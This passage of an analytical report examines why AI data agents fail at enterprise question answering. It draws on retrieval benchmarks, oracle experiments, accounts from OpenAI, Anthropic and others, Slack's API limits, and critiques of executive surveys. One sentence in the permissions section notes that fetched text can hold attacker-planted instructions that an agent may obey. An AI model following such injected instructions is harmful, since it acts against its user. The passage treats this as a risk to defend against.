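The team also built an agent system, RetailRAG, so that every model would have the same support. The model first gets a description of the tables, the columns they share and the formulas for common metrics. It then writes a plan that assigns each step to a source, and software inserts the result of one step into the next. If a step fails, the model repairs that step and keeps the rest. With the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B, RetailRAG answered 42.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 29.3% for the best of six existing systems.

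Even with this support, the best two of ten models, Qwen3.6-Plus and GPT-5.4, averaged 51.1% and 50.8%. Several tests above used newer models, which would probably do better. As questions got deeper, accuracy fell proportionally most on those that need only text. With gpt-oss-120B, it dropped by 65% on these questions, from 62.5% at level 1 to 22.1% at level 3, and by 56% on questions that need only tables, from 85.7% to 38.1%.

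RetailBridge's sources share clean identifiers for sellers, products and buyers, which most companies can't rely on. When the team introduced name variants, blank names, mixed date formats and typing errors into a quarter of the records, RetailRAG's accuracy on 200 questions fell from 41% to 23%, mainly because the agent treated the altered names as exact and missed the records. This is the best available measure of how much different names for the same customer reduce an agent's accuracy.

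### Chaining or searching

The main text of the RetailBridge paper identifies chaining across sources, not retrieval within each step, as the dominant bottleneck, but its appendix says the main difficulty is retrieving the evidence. The appendix reports four oracle tests, each of which gave RetailRAG one kind of correct information and left it to do the rest.

| What RetailRAG received | Level 1, tables | Level 1, text | Level 3, tables | Level 3, text | Level 3, both |
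|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 85.7% | 62.5% | 38.1% | 22.1% | 25.5% |
| The right source for each step | 86.7% | 63.3% | 39.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| The right plan | 87.6% | 75.0% | 59.4% | 25.0% | 44.4% |
| The right intermediate answers | – | – | 50.2% | 43.3% | 46.9% |
| The evidence for every step | 97.1% | 99.0% | 98.3% | 97.1% | 98.7% |

The scores in the first row match RetailRAG's results with gpt-oss-120B. Knowing the right sources hardly helped, as on WorkSurface-Bench. At level 3, the right plan helped a lot with tables but very little with text. At level 1, it helped with text but hardly at all with tables. The gains at level 2 were less regular, and the right plan lowered accuracy on text-only questions from 40.0% to 32.9%.

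When given the evidence for every step, RetailRAG answered nearly every question correctly, so reading the evidence and writing the answer are not the problem. But as in other oracle tests, the experimenter does some of the agent's thinking, since handing over Robert A.'s reviews requires first identifying Robert A. The appendix uses "retrieval" to mean evidence gathering, which includes both this identifying and the searching. The main text means a single search step when it says retrieval isn't the bottleneck, so the two statements are compatible.

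The paper's results only partly support its claim that chaining steps adds difficulty beyond that of the individual steps. The main text bases this claim on scores that fall as questions get deeper and need more sources. GPT-5.4 scored 74% at level 1. If each step of a longer question failed as often as a level-1 question, it would score 55% at level 2 and 41% at level 3. It actually scored 54% and 39%, so single-step failures are enough to explain the decline. They aren't enough for gpt-oss-120B, which scored 47% and 28% where the same calculation predicts 53% and 38%. Connecting the steps seems to be an extra difficulty mainly for weaker models.

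Questions that need several sources weren't clearly harder than questions that need only one. At level 3, eight of the ten models did better on the multi-source questions. The appendix attributes this to the mix of questions, because many of the multi-source ones use the sales pitches, which are the easiest texts to search.

The oracle tests also suggest that the system fails at individual searches, at least for text. Given the right intermediate answers, RetailRAG got 43.3% of the level-3 text questions right, 21 points more than without them but 54 points fewer than when given the evidence. Planning errors may account for some of those 54 points, since no test supplied both the plan and the intermediate answers. But at level 1, where there are no steps to chain, having the evidence still raised accuracy on text questions by 36.5 points.

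So for this model and these texts, errors in finding the right passage hurt performance more than errors in connecting the steps. Part of that loss may come from RetailRAG's search method, which uses only vector search over the text and takes the ten nearest passages. Keyword search found far more of the needed documents than vector search in the full Redwood archive, so a company could probably recover some of the loss by adding it. In the outage example, keyword search would help the agent find a contract by its customer's exact name, but not the two contracts that carry a parent company's name.

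## Reports from systems in use

Benchmarks use fixed data, but in a company that uses an agent every day, tables change, employees have different permissions, and software suppliers alter the terms on which outside tools can read data. Several companies have described how their agents cope with this. Their accounts explain things that benchmarks leave out, but each company chose what to publish, and companies seldom write about failed projects. Most of these companies also changed several things at once and had no comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much each change helped.

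### OpenAI's data agent

*Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that answers employees' plain-English questions about company data, for example in Slack, a workplace chat service. In January 2026 the agent ran on GPT-5.2 and covered 70,000 datasets holding over 600 petabytes, on a platform with more than 3,500 internal users. One employee complained that many tables were nearly identical, though some included logged-out users and others didn't.

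The agent uses six layers of context to tell such tables apart.

| Layer | What it contains | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Table usage | Column names and types, links between tables, past queries | How people usually join the tables |
| Human annotations | Descriptions written by experts on the data | Business meaning and known pitfalls |
| Code enrichment | What OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, learns from the code that builds each table | What a table leaves out and how often it updates |
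| Institutional knowledge | Slack messages, Google Docs and Notion pages | Launches, incidents, codenames and official definitions |
| Memory | Corrections saved from earlier conversations | Filters that the other layers don't reveal |
| Runtime context | Live queries to the data warehouse | The current state of a table |

A daily pipeline merges the first three layers into one description per table. According to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent* (2026), a newsletter article based on an interview with Tang, an embedding model turns each description into a single vector. When a question arrives, software finds the best-matching descriptions by vector search and exact text matching, and adds them to the prompt with any relevant memories. A separate service searches the documents and checks who may see them.

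The agent writes a query, runs it and inspects the result. If it gets zero rows, perhaps because it joined two tables on the wrong column, it looks for the cause and tries again. If a table's description is missing or out of date, the agent queries the table directly to see what it contains.

Memory stores facts that are hard to infer from other sources. In one case, the agent could identify the users in an experiment only by matching an exact string from the code that controls the experiment. Xu and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two runs of a question about the daily logged-in users of ChatGPT's image generation. The agent had been working for 22 minutes and 41 seconds without memory, and took 1 minute and 22 seconds with it. OpenAI chose this example, which compares speed but not correctness.

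OpenAI's team pairs test questions with SQL queries written by hand. Software runs the agent's query, compares both the SQL and the result with the hand-written version, and passes the comparison to a grader that allows harmless differences such as an extra column. The team runs these tests continuously during development to catch changes that make the agent worse. OpenAI published no accuracy figure, but it estimated to VentureBeat that the agent saves two to four hours of work per query.

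The most useful finding for other companies is that the code that produces a table defines what the table means. For example, a program might build a table of daily users from an event log and drop every event that came through another company's app. The finished table has columns for dates and users, neither of which shows the filter. Past queries may not help, because the people who wrote them either knew about the filter or overlooked it. Codex can read the program and record that the table covers only OpenAI's own apps.

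ByteByteGo reports that Codex takes 5 to 10 minutes per table to read all that code and works in batches of 100 to 200 tables. By May 2026 the platform had 90,000 datasets. Even if Codex processed all the tables in a batch at once, running the batches one after another would take at least 37 hours. Xu and colleagues' diagram of the process starts with popular tables, so rarely used ones may have less detailed descriptions.

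Tang told VentureBeat that finding the right table is "the biggest problem with this agent". The model tended to settle on a table too early, and it did better when the prompt made it compare more candidates first. It also did better with a little carefully chosen context than with everything the team could supply. The team first gave the agent about 40 tools, but cut them to about 13 because it confused those that did similar jobs.

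This supports the claim that retrieval accounts for the largest loss, if retrieval includes all evidence gathering. OpenAI's data is also unusually tidy, since code in a single repository produces every table on the platform. Most companies have tables that were made by hand or came with purchased software, so an agent would have more trouble choosing among them and would have no code to read.

### Two companies that measured the effect of context

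Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude handles 95% of the company's business analytics questions with about 95% accuracy. On the data team's test questions, Claude never scored above 21% without skills, which are folders of written instructions that the agent reads when it needs them. With skills, it consistently scored above 95%.

The main skill directs the agent to try the semantic layer first and, if that doesn't cover the question, to turn to about 30 reference files, which describe the tables in each business area and the mistakes people make with them. The agent therefore chooses among a few dozen files before it queries a warehouse with perhaps millions of fields.

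Better retrieval explains only part of the jump from 21% to 95%, because the skills also describe how a senior analyst would work. They include a review in which another agent attacks the draft answer, which raised accuracy by 6% but used 32% more tokens and increased waiting time by 72%. The 95% is also probably a favourable estimate, because Anthropic writes both the tests and the skills, and initially did not release the agent in a business area until it passed about 90% of that area's questions. Reference files that the team has corrected against one set of questions will do less well on new ones.

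In the team's most informative experiment, the agent could search thousands of files of old SQL from dashboards, data pipelines and analysts' notebooks. The team checked that the agent read some of them before every answer, but accuracy changed by less than one point. The files contained the answers to about 80% of the questions the agent got wrong, yet it was no more likely to fix these errors than the others. It couldn't tell which old query matched the new question.

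OpenAI had the same experience. The team embedded all its past queries, most of which were one-off explorations, and the agent copied bad examples. Results improved when the team ranked queries by trust, with those behind heavily used dashboards first. Anthropic instead distilled its old queries into the reference files. At both companies, people had to decide which past work was worth copying before searching it was useful.

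Anthropic groups most errors under three causes. The words of a question may match several plausible fields, the information may be out of date, or the agent may fail to find information that exists. Anthropic calls only the last a retrieval failure and says the first is by far the most common. But choosing among many candidate tables for "revenue" is also part of gathering evidence, so the first cause is consistent with the claim that retrieval is the bottleneck. Anthropic's remedy was to keep one official dataset for each concept and remove the near-copies, which suggests that a better search engine would not fix the problem.

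*Enhanced Agentic-RAG* (Chakraborty, Settles and Raghavendra, 2025) describes Genie, Uber's assistant that answers engineers' questions in Slack from internal documentation. Plain RAG gave too many inaccurate answers about security and privacy, so the team changed how it extracts text from Google Docs and added agents that rework the query, identify the right sources and clean up the results. According to ZenML's *Enhanced Agentic-RAG for Internal On-Call Support Copilot* (2025), a summary of Uber's post, acceptable answers rose by 27% and incorrect advice fell by 60%, both relative to the old system. Uber introduced all the changes together, so the share of the improvement due to better search is unknown.

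GitHub's *How we built an internal data analytics agent* describes a system similar to OpenAI's, with hundreds of users, and reports that well-organised context made it more accurate and three times faster. GitHub gives no accuracy figure either.

### Real tasks and the software around the model

The EnterpriseClawBench test takes its tasks from real office work at an AI start-up with more than 100 employees. Between March and May 2026, the staff sent requests to an agent in a chat program, attached files and expected finished files back. One employee wanted a daily project report based on a meeting transcript and colleagues' updates. Another wanted accounting entries checked against the company's rules on cost categories.

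Zhong and colleagues began with 5,291 requests and kept 852. They dropped requests that had a missing attachment or a dead link, or were too vague to turn into a self-contained task. This makes the test fair, but it also removes cases of missing evidence, which is one of the problems in real use. The remaining tasks mostly supply the files they need. Even so, the researchers read through the agents' work and found that agents often failed to locate the requested information in large files, or lost it later in a long task, though they don't report how often.

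The test provides more precise evidence about the agent program, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it in a loop. Zhong and colleagues ran 32 combinations of model and program on the 120 tasks that people had checked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 0.62 and 0.64 in three programs and 0.458 in a fourth, Hermes. Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 also scored lower in Hermes.

Hermes more often blocked these models from running scripts until someone approved, or cut off a long run before the agent had written its output file. The model and the attached files were the same, so the loss of about 0.17 comes from the program. Replacing Sonnet with the weaker Haiku in a single program led to a loss of 0.12 on the full set of tasks. A company that responded to such a result by replacing its search engine or its model would not be fixing the cause.

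The scores are rough because Sonnet 4.6 also did the marking. Its ranking agreed well with human ratings on 24 text outputs (a rank correlation of 0.79) but correlated negatively with them on 24 visual outputs (−0.26). That matters less for the Hermes result, since whether an output file is missing doesn't depend on the marker's judgement.

### Permissions at the time of the question

OpenAI's agent queries the warehouse with the access rights of the person asking. If that person can't read a table, the agent reports this or uses another dataset that the person is allowed to read. This enforces permissions, but two employees who ask the same question can get numbers from different tables. They can find out why only by comparing the queries and results that the agent links to.

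The warehouse checks permissions each time a query runs, but a document search usually works on copies indexed earlier, so it needs a separate permission check. OpenAI stores permissions with each copied document and applies them when someone asks a question. If a company relied on permissions recorded weeks ago, a search could return a folder that somebody has since made private.

*Self-service data analytics in Slack* (Peng and Zhao, 2026) describes an agent that Anthropic runs in Slack. The agent queries the warehouse through one shared account, so everyone in a channel can ask about anything the account can read. Anthropic therefore limits the account to approved tables and hides columns with personal data, and only the data team may add the agent to a channel. As a result, the agent can't answer a question that needs restricted data, even for an employee entitled to see it.

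Fetched text can also contain instructions planted by an attacker, which an agent may follow as if they came from its user.

### When a supplier restricts access

Third-party search tools reach a customer's data through connectors, which copy or query records held in other products. The maker of each product decides what connectors may do. On 29 May 2025 Slack, owned by Salesforce, changed its terms to prohibit bulk exports and any lasting copy or index of the data, as lawyers explain in *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (National Law Review, 2025).

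Slack also slowed down commercial apps that it hasn't approved for its marketplace. Slack's *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025) limits them to one request a minute and 15 messages per request. At that rate, copying a million messages takes 46 days. An app that a customer builds for itself can make at least 50 requests a minute with 1,000 messages each, so it can copy a million in about 20 minutes.

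Slack says that bulk copies could expose private conversations and bypass the limits on who can read which channel. The lawyers report that many people in the industry suspect Salesforce of keeping the data for its own AI products, which is compatible with Slack's explanation.

Glean, which sells search across all of a company's applications, lost its index of Slack messages. Cyprus Mail's *Salesforce blocks AI rivals from using Slack data according to reports* (2025) quotes Glean's complaint that the change hampers customers' ability to use their own data. Since March 2026, according to Glean's *Upgrade to Slack RTS*, Glean has sent each search to Slack when a user makes it. Glean can reorder the messages Slack returns, but it can't add ones that Slack's search missed. Emails forwarded into a channel no longer appear, and users who haven't individually authorised the connection see little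 beyond public channels.

Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API* states that keyword search is the default and doesn't match synonyms. Slack searches by meaning only if the customer pays for a plan that includes it and the query is phrased as a question. An agent looking for complaints about an outage may therefore have to phrase its query as a question to find one that never uses the word "outage". A search made from a public channel returns only public messages, even if the user can read private ones.

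These limits matter most for questions that need every relevant message. Glean's *Slack hybrid connector best practices* warns that broad or analytical questions may time out or return incomplete results, and advises users to split such questions into smaller ones. Customers can keep a full index only with a written exception from Slack.

Live search also has advantages, because the messages are current and Slack enforces its own permissions. Slack's own search reads other companies' products the same way and stores none of their data, according to Slack's *How we built enterprise search to be secure and private*.

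The restrictions limit outside vendors much more than companies that build their own tools. In August 2025 the lawyers warned that companies with their own language models trained on Slack archives would have to redesign those models. In October, Slack (2025) clarified that its rules on distributed apps and on the live search interface apply only to third parties. OpenAI's agent can search an embedded copy of the company's Slack messages partly because OpenAI built the agent in-house.

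This is the clearest support in these accounts for the persistence reading, since no model can read messages that the interface doesn't return.

### Documents that go out of date

When nobody maintained Anthropic's skills, their accuracy on the team's tests fell from about 95% at launch to about 65% a month later, because the data models that the skill files described kept changing. After the company renames a column or corrects a metric, the agent keeps following the old instructions. Better search wouldn't help, as with the pricing agent that quoted yesterday's price.

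Anthropic now keeps the skill files in the same repository as the code for its data models, so an engineer who changes a table updates its description in the same step. An automatic check flags changes that leave the skills untouched, and about 90% of changes to the data models now include an edit to a skill. The agent in Slack rereads the files in every conversation. Peng and Zhao also track the share of the agent's queries that go through the semantic layer. When that share drops for a business area, the cause is almost always an outdated file or a new kind of question that the layer doesn't cover.

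More documentation isn't always better. The team once refined its files three times in a row, and the score fell each time as the files grew longer. It also deletes instructions that newer models no longer need. Some apparent retrieval problems are therefore temporary, and Anthropic warns other companies against building much infrastructure for weaknesses that the next model may not have. But a newer model won't supply definitions that the company has yet to record.

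### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Engineers at Meta (2026) used coding agents on a data pipeline with more than 4,100 files, but the agents were slow to make useful edits. According to Meta, much of what the agents needed to know was only in engineers' heads. The team had more than 50 specialised agents read every file and write 59 short guides, which raised the share of modules covered by a guide from 5% to 100%. That figure measures coverage, not how much the later edits improved.

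Agents wrote the guides by reading the files, so at least part of this knowledge was already in the code, but reconstructing it for every task took too long. OpenAI's use of Codex also relies on the code containing this kind of knowledge. Anthropic instead had a model write metric definitions from raw tables and logs of past queries, and the agent was less accurate with these than with a smaller set written by people. The source may explain the difference, because the code that builds a table records what its makers decided, while query logs also contain users' misunderstandings of the table.

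Other conventions aren't recorded in any file, such as how a team treats seasonal effects in a forecast. Peng and Zhao recommend writing these down as skills too. Teams can also capture them from corrections. At Anthropic, a scheduled agent scans company channels every few hours for replies such as "that's the wrong table". It drafts a one-line fix to the relevant file and sends it to the person who owns that business area.

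That method can only catch errors that somebody notices. Anthropic admits that it has no robust solution for answers that are wrong but plausible, and people who ask an agent because they don't know the data are the least likely to spot them. If an agent missed the credit that a salesperson promised Dovewood on a call and reported zero, a manager who had never heard the recording would have no reason to question it. Anthropic adds a note to each answer saying where it came from and how recent the data is, and requires a person to approve any figure meant for the company's leadership.

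## Surveys of companies

Few companies publish accounts of their agents, but surveys cover hundreds that don't. In a study published in October 2026, MIT Technology Review Insights, the magazine's custom-content arm, surveyed 300 data, AI and technology executives. They reported that, on average, 34% of their agent projects reach production. Le Fil IA's *Connecter les agents IA aux connaissances de l'entreprise* (2026), an AI-written French summary that names no sponsor, adds that 55% of the executives called fragmented data a major challenge in widening agents' access to company knowledge.

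Insights had surveyed another 300 executives in February and March, in a study sponsored by Google Cloud. McCauley's *Scaling AI agents with trustworthy data* reports that AI could reach only 45% of the average company's data. In June, the news site VentureBeat polled 101 organisations with more than 100 employees for *The AI context gap*, part of its own research series. Petri's *AI Agents Go Mainstream* reports that Box surveyed 1,640 IT decision-makers in the US, the UK, France and Japan.

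| Survey | Who paid | Who answered | What the question covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insights, October (Le Fil IA) | A sponsor, not named | 300 executives | Challenges in widening agents' access to knowledge | 55% cite fragmented data |
| Insights, spring (McCauley) | Google Cloud | 300 executives | Agreement that the data platform is "the primary bottleneck" to scaling agents | 55% agree strongly or moderately |
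| VentureBeat | VentureBeat | 101 organisations | Whether they had traced a confident wrong answer to missing or inconsistent business context in the past six months | 57% had |
| Box | Box | 1,640 IT decision-makers | Whether agents' access to company content matters, and whether they have it | 96% call it important, 36% have connected agents across many uses |

The two figures of 55% match by coincidence, since one concerns access to knowledge and the other the whole data platform.

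### Access lags behind intention

Surveys are good at measuring how many companies want something and how many have it, because executives can usually answer both questions without working out why something failed. The AI Economy (2026), a newsletter, describes a survey with nearly the same gap as Box's: 94% of business leaders agreed that connected data is essential for AI, but 27% thought their own data, processes and applications were connected well enough. VentureBeat found that 25% of organisations ran a governed semantic layer in production and 34% were building one.

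Box's gap is a little narrower than it looks. Among companies already using or trying out agents, 36% have connected them to trusted content "across many use cases". That figure excludes a company with one well-connected support agent. Only 42% of the companies Box calls leading-edge, which tend to report the best returns, have connected their agents this broadly, so most of them are apparently doing well without broad access.

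The share of projects that reach production is harder to interpret because companies run pilots partly to find out which ideas to drop. A rate of 34% could therefore reflect sensible selection as well as missing data. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), based on more than 3,200 business and IT leaders, also suggests a low rate, with 25% of respondents having moved at least 40% of their AI experiments into production.

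### How the question shapes the answer

IDC (2026), the market research firm, asked 107 people, "What is your biggest challenge in making data available for AI-driven applications?" and reported that over 93% of organisations have some form of data challenge. That may well be right, but the question assumes a data challenge, so respondents could not answer that their biggest challenge was something else.

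Google Cloud's survey also doesn't show that data is a larger obstacle than other causes, because it didn't make executives choose between them. Executives rated four negative statements about their data systems, and more than half agreed that these systems were the primary bottleneck. Many might also have agreed with a statement that the primary bottleneck was unreliable models or unchanged ways of working.

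Box's survey let people choose only among barriers to giving agents access to content. Security and privacy came first (38%), then regulation (29%). Box nevertheless concludes that the harder work is in the "plumbing", because five operational barriers together drew more mentions than the first two, with 104 points against 67. The five are fragmented data (25%), difficult integration (24%), missing permissions or access controls (21%), poorly organised content (18%) and outdated or poor content (16%). If missing permissions or access controls count as a security problem, the order reverses, with 88 points for security and regulation against 83 for the rest.

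VentureBeat asked about the failure that matters most here, when an agent gives a confident wrong answer because its evidence was incomplete. The 57% is the share of organisations that saw this happen at least once in six months, so it doesn't show how many answers were wrong. The question also left out wrong answers with other causes, such as a misread contract or a bad calculation, so the survey can't show whether incomplete evidence is a more common cause. Retrieval is the main source of context for agents at 38% of organisations, and VentureBeat infers from this that it is also the main place where agents fail. But how widely a method is used doesn't show how often it fails, and the report doesn't break failures down by source of context.

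### Why complaints are a poor guide to causes

VentureBeat's *57% of enterprises have watched AI agents be confidently wrong* reports that 78% of companies that had built or were building a semantic layer had seen confidently wrong answers from AI agents, compared with 20% of companies with no plans to build one. Taken at face value, this would mean that semantic layers, which are meant to reduce wrong answers, increase them.

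VentureBeat thinks that companies start building such a layer after a bad experience. A summary on thenote.app gives another explanation, that companies with the layer detect failures better. Those companies may also use agents for more demanding work. One survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and the 20% probably represents only about five organisations, since at most a quarter of the 101 had no plans to build a layer.

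The overall figure rose from 57% to 68% in the July wave of the same survey, according to Renascence's *Enterprises with AI context layers report agent failures* (2026). The rise may not reflect a rapid deterioration, because both waves asked about the previous six months and those periods overlap by five months. With about 100 organisations in each wave, the 95% interval for the change runs from roughly −2 to +24 points, so the difference may come entirely from who happened to answer.

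In the October study by Insights, "production leaders", the executives who get 61% of their agent projects past the pilot stage, were more likely than the others to call security and privacy a major concern (72%). Presumably they worry more because their agents can reach more data. Concern about a barrier can therefore be a sign of progress, and the barriers mentioned most often aren't necessarily the most damaging.

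McCauley's data leaders, the 25 companies whose AI can reach more than 70% of their data, show the opposite pattern. All 25 trust their agents to be mostly or consistently accurate, compared with 22% of the companies whose AI can reach 30% or less, and only two of the 25 blame their data platform for holding agents back. McCauley concludes that trust is "unlocked at the data layer". That is plausible and fits the controlled experiments, but a company may also give its AI access to more data once its agents have proved reliable. Each executive also reported both data access and trust in agents, and someone who is optimistic about the company's AI will probably rate both highly.

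### Surveys that name another cause

The best-known alternative to the retrieval explanation comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 study by MIT's NANDA project, which develops infrastructure for networks of AI agents. Its headline finding is that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots had no measurable effect on profit, which it attributes to a "learning gap" and poor integration into workflows.

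Later articles attribute the 95% failure figure to different causes. Blake (2026) attributes it to poor integration and inconsistent data in *AI Agent Pilots Fail on Data Integration*, and to organisational failures in *Enterprise GenAI Pilots Fail to Move P&L 95% of the Time*, published less than four weeks later. *Reflections on the 2025 Gartner® Cloud DBMS Magic Quadrant™*, by the graph database vendor Neo4j, also changes the outcome, stating that 95% of pilots fail "to reach production", partly for lack of "contextual learning". It presents graph databases as the answer.

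The NANDA team's 5% success figure is weak. The team interviewed people at 52 organisations, collected 153 questionnaires at industry conferences and reviewed about 300 publicly announced projects. It counted a specialised tool as a success only if users or executives had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. It found that 20% of organisations had piloted such a tool and 5% had succeeded with one, so about a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded. The interviews are still useful as a record of what people dislike about these tools. But some of those complaints are about missing information. For example, an agent that forgets a correction lacks a fact that OpenAI's data agent would have stored in its memory.

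Other surveys suggest that the obstacle is management. MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy BCG surveyed 2,102 executives in 116 countries, and BCG (2025) reports that few organisations know how to redesign their workflows and governance for agents. Blake cites a report by Everest Group and Lean Solutions Group which found that 19% had significantly redesigned workflows. BCG advises companies on this kind of change, so it has a commercial interest in its finding, as Google Cloud does in a finding about data platforms.

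TechRadar covered two further reports. On 18 November, Hale (2026) reported in *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data* that over half of firms had abandoned AI projects over unclear goals. The headline recommends better data, but better search would not give a company clear goals. On 1 December, Hale (2026) reported in *New report claims that while insufficient budget is the biggest barrier* that lack of money was the main obstacle to scaling AI, although most bosses doubted that more money would be enough.

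The main problem a survey finds seems to depend largely on its topic. VentureBeat's research in early 2026 was about governance, and 31% of respondents named opaque vendors as the biggest obstacle. VentureBeat's *The Agentic Reckoning* (2026) identifies the runtime, the software that runs the agents, as the failure point. In the June survey, which was about retrieval and context, the failure point was context.

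The surveys least influenced by commercial interests are those of people who build agents. The complaint about reliability in *Measuring Agents in Production* came from 306 practitioners, but unreliability has several possible causes, so the complaint doesn't favour either side. McKinsey's 2026 survey is weak evidence against the bottleneck claim. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 11% of the survey's 1,719 respondents are scaling agents in knowledge management, one percentage point behind IT and ahead of every other part of the business. If finding company knowledge were the hardest job for agents, knowledge management should lag behind other areas. It may be ahead because people there can check the documents an agent returns, so missing one does little harm.

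### Sponsors, vague words and distant respondents

Companies that sell data products run many of these surveys. CData, which sells connectors, reports that 71% of AI teams spend over a quarter of their implementation time on data integration. The data management company Informatica found that half of companies already running agents name data quality and retrieval among their biggest barriers to production. *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026* (2026), published by ChapsVision, which owns the search company Sinequa, reports that 38% of 740 senior leaders struggle with data that doesn't update and 31% with data silos.

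A sponsor influences a survey mainly by choosing the questions, and a company that sells connectors has little reason to ask how often agents misread a document they already have. None of this suggests that the answers are invented.

Informatica's "data quality and retrieval" also combines two problems that need different fixes, since a better search would still return an outdated price. VentureBeat's "context" covers wrong metrics, stale definitions and missing documents, and only the last is clearly a search failure. The October study by Insights divides "knowledge" into three parts: what things mean, memory of past events, and how to carry out procedures. A company can lack knowledge of procedures because nobody wrote them down.

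Estimates of "data readiness" also differ widely. In Teradata's *Arrested Automation*, 77% of respondents estimate that at most a fifth of their data and knowledge is ready for agents to use reliably, while McCauley reports that AI can access 45% of company data on average. Both could be true, since an agent may have access to data that it can't use reliably. But few companies have probably measured either share, and it isn't obvious whether they should count files, tables or gigabytes.

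Many respondents also don't work closely with the systems they describe. Teradata found a 12% gap between C-suite executives and vice-presidents over whether their organisation already operates with agents. In Sinequa's *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026* (2026), which reports the same survey as ChapsVision, 51% claim to have agents in production, but about 71% run nothing more advanced than assistive tools, which look up knowledge but can't pursue a goal on their own. Some of the reported problems with agents must therefore be problems with search assistants. VentureBeat's respondents are closer to the work, as 39% are managers and 27% are staff without management duties.

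An agent's errors are hard to diagnose even for people who work closely with it. Gruenbaum and colleagues ran the agents themselves and couldn't tell whether an agent had failed to find a record or had found it and ignored it. An executive who recalls six months of agent errors for a questionnaire has far less evidence.

Surveys may undercount retrieval failures, because people notice when an agent crashes or refuses, but a credit total that leaves out four customers looks normal. The 28% of VentureBeat's respondents who reported no confident wrong answers traced to bad context may have better data or may not have checked for such errors.
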